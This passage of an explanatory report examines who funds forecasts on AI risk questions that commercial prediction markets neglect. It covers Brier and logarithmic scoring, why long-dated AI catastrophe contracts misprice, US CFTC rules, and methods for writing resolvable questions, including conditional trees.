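# Who pays to forecast AI risk questions that no commercial market will support

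## What a forecast is, and why some forecasts have no buyer

Judgmental forecasting is the practice of putting probabilities on future events and later checking them against what happened. Weather services have decades of measurements and can leave most of the job to computer models. There is no long record of disasters caused by artificial intelligence (AI) from which to calculate a rate, so anyone who wants to know how likely one is has to ask people (or, lately, AI systems) for their judgment, and then needs a way to tell good judgment from bad. This takes money, which is hard to find because a forecast that would help thousands of organisations prepare may not give any one of them a reason to buy it.

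### One question about AI

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median AI expert answered 62% and the median member of the public 35%, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Superforecasters, who were among the most accurate forecasters in earlier contests, gave 70%.

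A forecasting question needs a closing date and a written rule for deciding the answer. The date here is the end of 2050. The thresholds of 50 deaths and $100 billion make much of the rule precise, but somebody still has to decide what "AI-driven" covers. A similar question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, is *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* Its rule settles several such cases in advance. The crash of an aircraft piloted by an AI counts. So does a cyberattack that takes down a service like Gmail, provided the attackers could not have managed it without the AI. If a company's chatbot embarrasses it and its share price falls, that loss does not count.

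The RAND Forecasting Initiative's proposed question *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025) has a ten-year limit but links to a news story instead of giving a rule for resolving it. Two people could both answer 5% and mean different things. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, their paper on the institute's panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for writing detailed criteria. Such criteria leave forecasters less room to read a question differently, and without them nobody can check accuracy later.

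A question is resolved when someone applies the rule and settles the answer, which can differ from what a casual reader would expect. The same 2026 survey included a question on whether the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided that this did not meet the criterion, because the company had already released both models.

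### Markets, tournaments and panels

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoff depends on an event. The economists Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe the simplest kind, which pays, say, $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose a contract on the AI question sells for 62 cents. A trader who believes the true chance is 70% expects an average payout of 70 cents, so she buys, which pushes the price up, while a trader who believes it is 50% sells. Readers treat the resulting price as a probability, though Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that the market's expectation can differ from that of the typical participant. The winners' money comes from the losers or from a subsidy, which is money a sponsor puts in without expecting to get it back.

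In a forecasting tournament, people submit probabilities instead of trading, and the organiser ranks or pays them by accuracy. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe the best-known one, a contest on geopolitical questions sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, won. It trained its volunteers, put the best of them into elite groups and tuned the formula that combined their answers, and it beat the simple average of the crowd.

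The word "superforecaster" comes from that contest. The team recruited thousands of people online and each year gave the name to the top 2%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. (The firm that grew out of the project now also adds top performers from its public forecasting site.) Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, found that superforecasters did not slip back toward the average the next year, as would be expected if they had been partly lucky. This held two years running and across hundreds of questions. Those questions were geopolitical, so it is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that the skill carries over to forecasting AI disasters in 2050.

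An expert panel is a selected group that a sponsor pays to give probabilities and reasons on set questions. The 62% came from such a panel. Murphy and colleagues send it five or six questions about once a month and pay each expert $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 a survey; superforecasters get half that. Because the fee doesn't depend on accuracy, a sponsor can ask about dull or distant matters that no trader would bet on. But the fee alone gives panelists no reason to think hard, so the organisers add prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons.

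### How to score a probability

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Someone who says 70% scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. These are the scores that the three median answers to the AI question would earn:

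| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (superforecasters) | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 62% (experts) | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 35% (public) | 0.42 | 0.12 |

Some older work uses a version of the score that adds the squared gap for "it happens" to the squared gap for "it does not", which doubles every figure. The Good Judgment Project's tournament was scored that way, so its numbers look worse than they would under the modern version.

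Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Let q be the probability a forecaster believes and p the one she states. Her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She cannot change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, when she states exactly what she believes. If she believes 70% and says so, she expects a score of 0.21. If she says 90% to look decisive, she expects 0.25.

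A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects to do best by stating her true belief. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. For example, if the penalty is the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, rather than the squared gap, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for saying 100%. A sponsor who paid forecasters by this rule would receive many forecasts of 0% and 100%.

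Proper rules differ in how heavily they penalize a forecaster for rounding a small risk down to almost nothing, which matters when the forecasts concern rare catastrophes. Good Judgment Open, the public site mentioned above, uses the Brier score. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If one person puts a disaster at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and the disaster happens, their Brier scores are close, at 0.81 and 0.98, but their logarithmic scores are 2.3 and 4.6. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently however much data comes in, so a sponsor has to choose a rule with the purpose in mind.

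None of these scores means much on a single question, because one event decides the whole ranking. Over many questions, one can measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely come true. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score accounts for this because forecasters also score better on it by moving toward 0 or 100% when they have good reason to.

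### Why the users do not pay

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can stop non-payers from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates the second condition with Bob, who pays for a streetlight but cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by its light. A published forecast is much the same. If a hospital group commissions an estimate of how likely AI-caused outages are and puts it online, rival hospitals, insurers and ministries can all read it without paying, and each extra reader adds no cost.

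Suppose that the estimate costs $100,000 to produce and that ten hospital groups would each save $30,000 by having it. Together they would save $300,000, so the estimate is worth producing. But no group will spend $100,000 to save $30,000, and if they try to split the cost, each does best by letting the other nine pay, which is called free riding. If all ten wait for the others to pay, the estimate never gets made.

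People sometimes produce public goods despite free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* discusses, among other things, how they come to do so voluntarily. *What drives television weather coverage?*, an article on American broadcasting, classes weather forecasts, for example, as a textbook public good but observes that television stations supply a great deal of weather coverage anyway. Stations gain from having viewers, whether or not the viewers pay for the forecast. Freebairn and Zillman (2002), in *Funding meteorological services*, favour government funding and free provision to all for general forecasts and warnings. They consider tailored services for small groups of specialised users closer to ordinary private goods, which the users can be charged for.

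Forecasts about AI divide the same way. A client that keeps a forecast to itself can expect to get its money's worth, which solves the payment problem, but nobody else can use the forecast to prepare. In the forum discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute mentions private research the institute has completed on AI and cybersecurity.

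Some published forecasts pay for themselves because people trade for reasons that have nothing to do with forecasting. Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) sorts traders into savers, who want their wealth to grow; gamblers, who want a thrill; and sharps, who profit from better analysis. Sharps need somebody to win money from. They can find such people in interest rate markets, because firms with money at stake will pay to protect themselves against a move in rates, and in election markets, because many people enjoy the excitement of betting on a presidential race. In both cases the public gets a probability as a by-product. Futures markets and professional economists already forecast interest rates, inflation and unemployment, according to a 2026 article in the magazine Asterisk by the head of an AI forecasting company.

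The Works in Progress essay did not expect these markets to grow much, but the two largest now take billions of dollars in bets a month. Its account of who trades has held up better, since sports make up roughly 90% of the volume on Kalshi, one of the two. By that account, bets on the AI question would be hard to sell, because a contract that may not pay out until the end of 2050 has little appeal for gamblers or savers. An insurer might want protection against an AI disaster, but according to the essay there is probably not much demand for hedging particular events, as opposed to the market prices those events move.

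### Whether a forecast is worth its cost

A sponsor can take the place of the missing gamblers. In *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a market as an "information prize" and argues that it needs no entertainment value if someone who wants the information pays the traders. The blog post *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money” as well as “smart money”* (2024) suggests that governments and foundations could support markets that give everyone fast and accurate forecasts.

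A forecast may have no buyer because it costs more than it is worth. Hanson concedes that buyers won't necessarily value information above what it costs to supply. A forecast is valuable when it changes what somebody does. Suppose a ministry can spend $20 million on a backup system that would avert a $100 million loss if the AI event happened. The system is worth building if the probability is above 20%. The public's 35% and the superforecasters' 70% are both above that, so the ministry should build either way, and paying to learn which group is nearer the truth would be a waste. If the system costs $50 million instead, the threshold rises to 50%, which falls between the two estimates, so the decision depends on which group is nearer the truth.

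Works in Progress makes this objection in an essay arguing that people tend to act the same way at 60% as at 63%, and often even at 75%, so a sponsor gets little from extra precision. A subsidised market must also reward many traders, while a hired team is a single payee and will explain its reasoning. The objection seems right for questions on which a competent analyst already gets close, but it is weaker for AI, where informed people's estimates often differ by tens of percentage points. Either way, making a forecast free to read lets more people use it but doesn't show that it would change any of their decisions, so the case for paying has to be made question by question.

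Those who do pay have different motives. Governments buy forecasts for their own analysts, as the US intelligence agencies did with the tournament that produced the superforecasters. Foundations and private donors pay for the public's benefit. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and the donor Craig Falls funded the AI panel. Neither source is secure, and in 2026 the largest philanthropic forecasting fund and the main US public programme on policy questions both closed. AI companies have an interest in knowing which dangers their models pose, but also in hearing that those dangers are small. Bettors pay for forecasts through their losses, mostly without intending to. The platforms that host them make their money from trading, so they list the questions that people want to bet on.

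## Which AI questions commercial markets leave unanswered

Traders can bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month, and on what Anthropic will be worth when it goes public. They mostly cannot bet on how many bookkeepers will have jobs in five years, or on whether AI will cause a disaster by 2050. Anyone thinking of paying for a forecast should first find out whether traders will supply it for free, which usually takes only a few checks.

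### What the two largest platforms sell

The best count of what traders supply comes from the 2026 Asterisk article on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets. Its author started with about 194,000 markets, nearly all from between January 2024 and early March 2026. Removing sports, cryptocurrency prices, entertainment, weather, company earnings and similar categories left 13,500. The author then sorted these by how they might benefit a reader and kept 6,797, or 3.5% of the original number, as potentially useful.

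The sorting relied on tools from the author's own AI forecasting company, FutureSearch. At the end of the article, the author predicts that people will ask a chatbot about the future instead of looking up a market price, so the author has a commercial interest in markets looking bad. Some of the filtering is also debatable, since an investor might well want earnings forecasts. But the main finding doesn't depend on those choices. Sports dominate Kalshi, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's volume.

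The US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), is friendly to these markets, and its figures support the same conclusion. Its *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) puts trading on all the prediction markets registered with it at over $25 billion in 2025. Sports contracts accounted for about $6 billion in December alone, according to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), a newsletter article for investors.

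Even the useful markets are lopsided. The Asterisk article sorts them into five groups and gives totals for four:

| Use to a reader | Markets | Volume | Where much of the money went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching known risks | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Geopolitics, the largest category |
| Predicting policy | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | A US government shutdown ($288 million), Judy Shelton's nomination to chair the Federal Reserve ($238 million) |
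| Interpreting news | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | US interest rates (85%) |
| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | Speculation about the Epstein files (two-thirds) |

AI falls in the fifth group, markets that might produce new information. The author found a few dozen AI markets. Those on which labs would have the top models on certain dates had $25 million of volume, about a tenth of the volume on the Shelton nomination. The author thought these markets were not good enough to help a firm choose a supplier or a policymaker choose a regulation. For example, Kalshi's weekly contract on the best AI ends too soon to guide a decision, and it settles by the rankings on Arena, a site where users vote for the answers they prefer.

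The study compared prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with outcomes. Higher trading volume went with better accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, but there was no statistically significant relationship in shorter ones. The author suggests that popular short markets may attract uninformed traders, or that a few people may place most of the money. This correlation doesn't prove that adding money to a quiet market would improve its accuracy. Still, it's a concern for AI risk forecasting, because most of those questions need long markets, which seem to benefit from volume but attract the least of it.

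### AI contracts on sale in late 2026

The staple AI question on commercial markets is which company will have the best model at the end of the month. In mid-October 2026, Polymarket's traders gave Google a 70% chance and Anthropic 23%, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026). Meta's price rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% after the company released new models, so traders were at least following the news.

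In the summer of 2026, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*, a page on a site that tracks market data, recorded little trading in the year-end version of the same contest. Trading totaled $1,400 on the Google contract and $194 on the OpenAI contract. Contracts on a "Company B" and a "Company D", apparently placeholders, had no trades, so their listed price of 50 cents should not be read as a forecast. These figures are only a rough guide because a tracker can miss trades.

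AI questions do attract money when investors care about the answer. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* opened in August 2026 and had $319,365 of volume by early November across eight outcomes. That averages about $40,000 per outcome, close to the $42,000 median that Asterisk reports for useful markets. Traders gave a 66% chance to a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion. However, buying both "Yes" and "No" on that outcome cost about $1.06 for a certain payout of $1, so the price is only accurate to within a few cents. Polymarket also takes bets on the date in *Anthropic IPO by __?*.

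Polymarket also has a market on whether the "AI bubble" will burst by the end of 2026. It stood at 6% on October 10, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). That figure means little without the market's definition of bursting.

All of these contracts concern who is winning or what companies are worth. The essay *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* calls Polymarket's AI questions coarse. It proposes that AI companies and donors fund markets on whether models will reach set scores on difficult tests, and on what official employment and wage figures will be for particular occupations in one, two and five years. The employment contracts could help a student choose a degree or a government decide whether to retrain bookkeepers.

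### Who would take the bet?

One way to judge whether people would enjoy betting on a question is to ask whether strangers would argue about it in a bar. They would argue about which company has the best chatbot, but probably not about how many bookkeepers the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts.

After launching in 2021, Kalshi listed weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, the kind of dull, regular question that experts had recommended. They averaged $8,000 of volume each, according to Asterisk. One market, on whether German cases would exceed 35,000, traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and cases did exceed that number. No hospital system or disease agency seems to have used the prices.

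A topic that attracts few traders now may attract many later. Wars attract a lot of betting, and the article reports 199 conflict markets that settle daily or weekly. But it notes that a story must already be large before it draws enough traders to give a useful probability, so these markets help people follow a known danger but don't alert them to a new one. If the same holds for AI, a market on AI-run cyberattacks would attract enough traders only after the first very damaging attack, which is too late to help a company decide whether to strengthen its defences.

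Hedgers, who buy contracts to soften losses they already face, can take the place of people who bet for fun. Many people stand to lose from AI, but according to *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, firms have not created enough demand for protection against its effects on employment. One likely reason is that the contracts match the losses poorly. A bookkeeper could lose her job while national employment of bookkeepers holds steady, and her contract would pay nothing. The losses of an insurer covering thousands of firms would follow the national figure more closely.

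Hedgers would also distort the price a little, because someone who fears a loss will pay more for protection than it is worth on average, as people do for house insurance. The essay concedes that prices may then be biased estimates. That bias seems acceptable for a question that now has no price at all.

### Money locked away for years

A long wait for payment can stop a market from working even when people are interested. Suppose a ten-year contract pays $1 if some AI disaster happens, and the true chance is 1%. The platform pays no interest on stakes, while a safe investment such as a government bond returns 4% a year. Over ten years, each dollar in the bond grows to 1.04¹⁰, or $1.48.

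Suppose a trader thinks the price is too high. She sells, which on these platforms amounts to buying the "No" side. If "Yes" costs p, "No" costs 1 − p, and it will pay 99 cents on average. She does better than the bond only if

0.99 > 1.48 × (1 − p), which means p above about 33%.

Another trader, who thinks the price is too low, buys "Yes". He pays p now and can expect one cent in ten years. He does better than the bond only if

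0.01 > 1.48 × p, which means p below about 0.7%.

At any price between 0.7% and 33%, both should buy the bond instead. A price of 20% would be twenty times too high, but sensible traders would have no reason to correct it, and a newspaper could still report that "markets see a one-in-five chance of disaster".

A trader who bets against the event at 20% cannot count on beating the bond by getting out early. She pays 80 cents for "No". After five years, with five still to run, sellers will step in at any price above 18.6%, which values "No" at about 81 cents. She has made barely 2%, while the bond would have made her nearly 22%. To do better, she needs somebody to push the price down sooner, and everyone who might do that faces the same choice between the bet and the bond.

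Interest on stakes narrows the gap. If the platform pays 3% a year on the amount staked, win or lose, each dollar earns 34 cents over the ten years, so the trader gives up only 14 cents by not buying the bond, instead of 48. This table keeps the true chance at 1% and the safe return at 4%:

| Length of contract | Interest on stakes | Buyers act below | Sellers act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | None | 0.96% | 4.8% |
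| 5 years | None | 0.82% | 18.6% |
| 10 years | None | 0.68% | 33% |
| 10 years | 2% | 0.79% | 21.5% |
| 10 years | 3% | 0.88% | 12.9% |
| 10 years | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| 24 years | None | 0.39% | 61% |

In theory, the gap closes when the interest matches the safe return. Traders still pay fees, though, and have to trust that the platform will exist in ten years.

A platform can afford to pay interest if it puts the stakes in safe investments while the contract runs. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an essay by someone who runs the risk-forecasting group Sentinel, mentions 4% annual interest on a market about J.D. Vance winning the 2028 US presidential election. That contest is famous enough to attract bettors without interest payments. One listing doesn't establish that a platform pays interest on all its markets, or that it would promise a rate for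 ten years. That depends on the terms of each contract.

The wait matters much less for short questions. The bubble contract had under three months left in October, and a safe investment earns less than 1% over that period. Locked-up money could therefore explain an error of at most about one percentage point in the 6% price.

On the 2050 question that opened this report, the long wait for a payout could leave a market's price far from the right probability. If the experts' 62% were exactly right and a contract paid out only at the end of 2050, without interest, traders would buy only below 24% and sell only above 85%. The public's 35%, the experts' 62% and the superforecasters' 70% all lie in between, so the price could stay at any of the three. A contract that paid on the day of the disaster would be more attractive to buyers, who might not have to wait so long, but the people betting against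 it would still have to wait until 2050.

### Very small probabilities

Markets can misprice very unlikely events even in contracts that last only a year. Suppose the true chance of some AI accident is 0.1% and the price is 2%. A seller puts up 98 cents and will almost certainly get $1 back, but the expected return is only 1.9%, while a bond pays 4%. The price can therefore stay at twenty times the true probability, and it may well rise to that level because some people like a cheap ticket with a large prize.

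In early November, a trader on the Anthropic listing could pay 99.8 cents to bet against a valuation above $2.5 trillion and collect $1 if she was right. She could make at most a fifth of a cent, so she had little reason to work out whether the true chance of such a valuation was one in a thousand or one in ten thousand.

It also takes a long time to learn who forecasts small risks well. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to each of a hundred unrelated dangers, and another gives 1%. If the first is right, there is a 90% chance that none of them happens, and if the second is right, there is still a 37% chance. So even when two forecasters differ by a factor of ten, the outcomes can easily fail to show who was better. A trader's profits in a market depend on those same outcomes. For small risks, a sponsor may therefore get more by paying for the reasoning behind a forecast than by paying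 for accuracy alone.

### Payouts that nobody can spend

Real-money bets on human extinction fail because anyone who bets that it will happen can never collect. A commenter on *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* raised this problem, and had seen people bet against AI extinction for play points with the remark "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead".

In a ten-year market on human extinction, nobody should pay anything for "Yes", because it pays out only when no one is left to collect. "No" pays a dollar in every future in which its buyer is alive to spend it. If "Yes" trades at p, she can pay 1 − p now for a dollar in ten years or buy a bond, which would also be worthless if she died. Her choice is the same whether she puts the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. With a 4% bond and no interest on stakes, she prefers "No" whenever "Yes" trades above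 about 32%. Below that, nothing keeps the price at any particular level. Because the probability of extinction doesn't affect her choice, the price carries no information about it.

A trader who expects other people to grow more worried can profit without waiting for the end, by buying "Yes" today and selling it at a higher price next year. But her buyer would then own a claim that he can never collect, so he would have to resell it too. A price that depends on such resales measures what traders expect other traders to feel. A sponsor can't fix this by adding money, because the sponsor's dollars would also be worthless if the end came.

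The objection rules out bets on extinction, but it weakens as the imagined disaster gets smaller. An event that kills 50 people leaves banks and exchanges working, so the payout keeps its value. One that killed millions might close the exchange, or it might leave survivors badly in need of cash, which would make a payout worth more than usual. The essay suggests that if a large insurer sold cover against catastrophes, perhaps at five cents on the dollar, organisations like Sentinel would have more to spend when one happened.

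### What American law allows

In the United States, the Commodity Exchange Act gives the CFTC authority over futures and similar contracts on commodities. According to the CFTC, the Act's definition of a commodity excludes little besides onions and film box-office receipts, so contracts on AI can fall under it. Several state gambling authorities are disputing in court whether the Act covers event contracts.

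Congress singled out contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, unlawful conduct or similar activity. Under the statute, the CFTC "may determine" that such contracts are contrary to the public interest and so keep them off exchanges, but under the agency's own 2011 rule, exchanges "shall not list" them (Milbank, *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive Framework for Prediction Markets*, 2026).

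The CFTC has just changed that rule. In May 2024, under earlier leadership, it proposed to treat every contract in the listed categories as contrary to the public interest. It withdrew that proposal in February 2026, proposed a new approach in June and approved the final version on December 4, 2026, according to Gayed. The new rule takes effect 60 days after official publication, so the 2011 version still applies.

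Under the new rule, a contract "involves" a listed activity only if its settlement depends on something happening in that activity. Such a contract faces a public-interest review but no automatic ban. The June proposal would have the CFTC weigh how much useful information the price provides, whether the contract threatens market integrity, and whether the exchange can run it properly.

Contracts on AI model rankings, share prices or employment seem to fall outside the listed categories. Contracts on accidents, such as the crash of an aircraft piloted by an AI, most likely do too. A contract on AI-assisted cyberattacks would probably be open to review because it involves a crime, as would one on an AI-designed biological attack because it involves terrorism. Either an accident or an attack could settle the 2050 question. An exchange could exclude attacks to avoid review, but then the price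 would leave out the dangers that worry many people most.

The law discourages such contracts more than it forbids them. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* describes how an exchange can certify that a new contract complies with the rules and list it without the CFTC's approval. The exchange then bears the risk of a later review. It may accept that risk for a contract on a war in the headlines, which brings in a lot of fees, but a contract on AI-assisted bioterrorism would bring in little and attract terrible press.

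Insider trading is a problem even for the popular AI contracts. OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets, according to Asterisk, and staff at any AI company may know about a new model weeks before the public does. The agency's December 3 proposal would also restrict advertising, "risk-free" bonuses and the use of credit cards, Gayed reports. These limits might reduce the amount people bet for fun, but very little of that money has gone to questions on AI risk.

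Locked-up money and a lack of interested traders do more to explain why an AI question has no market than legal trouble, which is rarely the main reason. Traders bet billions on wars even though wars are on the list of sensitive subjects, and almost nobody bets on employment figures, which raise no legal difficulty.

### Ten AI questions, sorted

In the table, "supplied" means that people trade the question enough for its price to be informative. "Thin" means that a price exists, or easily could, but is backed by little money. "Absent" means that a useful real-money price is unlikely to exist. The evidence is strongest for the first three rows and the employment row, and the other labels are judgments based on the causes above. All ten questions are unconditional, because conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does, are even harder to trade.

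| Question | Supply | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Which company will have the top model at the end of this month? | Supplied | People enjoy the bet and get paid within weeks |
| What will Anthropic be worth when it goes public? | Supplied | Investors already follow it, and the contract ends by December 2027 |
| Which company will have the top model at the end of the year? | Thin | Bettors can have the same fun monthly without the wait |
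| Will a model reach a set score on a named test within two years? | Thin | Few people follow the test, and money is locked up for two years |
| Will Congress require licences for advanced AI models by 2029? | Thin | Little excitement until a bill is close to passing |
| Will employment in a named occupation fall below a set level within five years? | Absent | Dull to bet on, little hedging so far, five-year wait |
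| Will an AI-assisted cyberattack do $1 billion of damage within five years? | Absent | Five-year wait, and the contract settles on a crime |
| Will terrorists use an AI-designed pathogen within ten years? | Absent | Tiny probability, ten-year wait, likely legal review |
| Will an AI-driven event kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050? | Absent | 24-year wait, and the contract could settle on a crime |
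| Will AI cause human extinction by 2050? | Absent | Nobody could collect the payout |

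## Writing a question that can be settled and scored

When no market covers a worry about AI, a sponsor has to turn it into a question that forecasters can answer. "AI will wipe out office jobs" and "an AI company will lose control of its models" are too vague, because two people could look back from 2031, agree on every fact and still disagree about whether either had come true.

### Four tests

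The essay *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* gives four tests for a contract. Anyone must be able to check the outcome, the data behind it must be published in the same form until the contract ends, no trader should be able to move the outcome, and enough people must want to trade. Its example of a bad contract is whether AI will have caused sales of Cheerios cereal to double by 2030. Nobody can check whether AI was the cause, because nobody can observe what sales would have been without it. Someone with a few million dollars could also distort the sales of a single product.

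The table applies the tests to two questions about AI. Yearly employment estimates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which cover about 830 occupations, would settle the first.

| Test | Will the BLS report fewer than a set number of bookkeepers for 2030? | Will a leading AI company admit by 2030 that it lost control of a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone check it? | Yes, by reading the published figure | No, people will argue over "leading" and "lost control" |
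| Will the data keep coming? | Very likely | Only if companies choose to disclose |
| Is it hard to game? | Yes, no trader can hire or fire enough bookkeepers | No, a company can settle it by keeping quiet |
| Do enough people care? | Not so far | Yes |

The bookkeeper question's problem is easier to solve because a sponsor can pay people to take an interest in it, whereas money can't settle an argument about what "lost control" means.

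But the bookkeeper question has a clear answer because it leaves out AI. As the essay concedes, such a contract would not show how much of a fall in employment AI had caused. This limitation matters a great deal to a ministry deciding whether to tax AI, but hardly at all to a student choosing a degree, who cares how many jobs there will be, whatever the reason.

A sponsor can have someone else check a draft question for ambiguities before forecasters see it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) instructs a reviewer to work through a checklist and then grade the question "bad", "meh", "good" or "great". A "good" question may have small flaws, but they should be unlikely to make reasonable people disagree about the answer.

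### A clear rule that missed the event

A question can have a clear resolution rule and still not tell readers what they wanted to know. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 25% chance of a restriction on model release by 2028 and 50% by 2030. The later US order against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did not count as one, because both models were already public.

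Sticking to the wording was right. Some forecasters had given late dates because they expected governments to regulate how people use models instead of stopping releases, which is close to what happened. A looser reading would have penalised them for a good argument. But a foreign company that depends on one of these models doesn't care whether the government steps in a day before release or a month after. If it had read the 25% as its chance of losing access by 2028, it would have greatly underestimated its risk.

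Researchers at the same institute had already described a way to catch such problems. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had question writers imagine cases where a rule would give a misleading "yes" or "no". Somebody listing the ways a government could restrict a model would probably have thought of restricting one already on sale. The institute could then have asked two questions, one about restrictions before release and one about restrictions at any time.

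### Nearer events that bear on a distant risk

Some questions, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, are too distant to score in time to be useful. A sponsor can instead ask about nearer events that would change the estimate of the distant event. McCaslin and colleagues looked for such nearer events by interviewing 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each.

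Each interviewee began by estimating the chance that AI would cut the human population below 5,000 before 2100. The interviewer then asked for events, usually by 2030, that were at least 10% likely and would raise that estimate a lot. The interviewee picked the best one, made it more specific and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. They usually repeated this for two later dates, each time assuming the earlier events. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram whose branches show each event happening or not happening and how the final probability changes. Interviewees could win $1,000 if their idea became one of the best questions.

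A team of writers turned the ideas into 75 questions with full rules. One idea was that AI systems might take away people's ordinary freedoms. The finished question could resolve "yes" by 2030 in several ways, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or stopping at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Where no statistic existed, the writers sometimes named a judge. One question would resolve "yes" if the researcher Joe Carlsmith said he was at least 90% confident that a type of AI he had defined existed. That is easy to check, but the outcome depends on one man's opinion.

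The researchers then measured how much each question would teach a forecaster about the distant risk. Call the distant risk U and the nearer event c. The value of information is

P(c) × D(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U given not c), P(U)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a probability has moved. For a move from q to p it equals p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The score is the result divided by the most the forecaster could learn, which is the value of knowing U itself. A dramatic but almost impossible event scores badly, as does a likely event that would change nobody's mind.

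One superforecaster put extinction at 0.1% and the loss-of-freedoms event at 0.5%, but would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if the event happened. Half of this forecaster's extinction risk therefore came from scenarios in which the event happened (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). If it did not happen, the estimate would fall to about 0.05%. By the formula, learning whether the event happens would resolve 25% of the forecaster's uncertainty.

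Eight superforecasters rated 13 of the interview questions and 10 popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 platform questions. Among questions that settle by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. Among those that settle later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

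This comparison favours the interview questions in one respect, because the superforecasters who gave the final ratings had also helped to pick those questions out of the 75, after about a minute's thought on each. The platform questions were chosen mainly for their popularity. The averages also depend heavily on individual forecasters. The loss-of-freedoms question had the highest average among those settling by 2030, at 3.55%, but it would have been about 0.5% without the forecaster in the example.

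The ratings also depend on who gives them. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts surveyed put it at 17%. For the experts, the most informative question was whether anyone would have built a safe general AI by 2070. The answer would resolve nearly 15% of their uncertainty but 0.4% of the superforecasters'. A sponsor therefore has to decide which group's forecasts the answer should be able to change.

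A tree also leaves some estimates unscored. In 2031 it will be clear whether AI systems froze people's assets, but not whether such an event should raise the chance of extinction to 10%. The researchers found that forecasters often struggled to keep these linked estimates consistent. For example, someone who gives a warning event a 50% chance, and extinction a 5% chance if it happens, can't put the overall chance of extinction at 1%, because that path alone contributes 2.5%.

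The researchers call the full process very labour-intensive and suggest shortening the interviews or using AI for some of the work. The experts were willing to propose questions but much less keen to rate them. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), anyone can now forecast extinction by 2100 alongside four of the most informative events.

### Why a good law can look harmful

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if a second event happens. Metaculus collects such forecasts in pairs, one assuming that the second event happens and one assuming that it doesn't. The difference between the two probabilities may not be the effect of the second event on the first.

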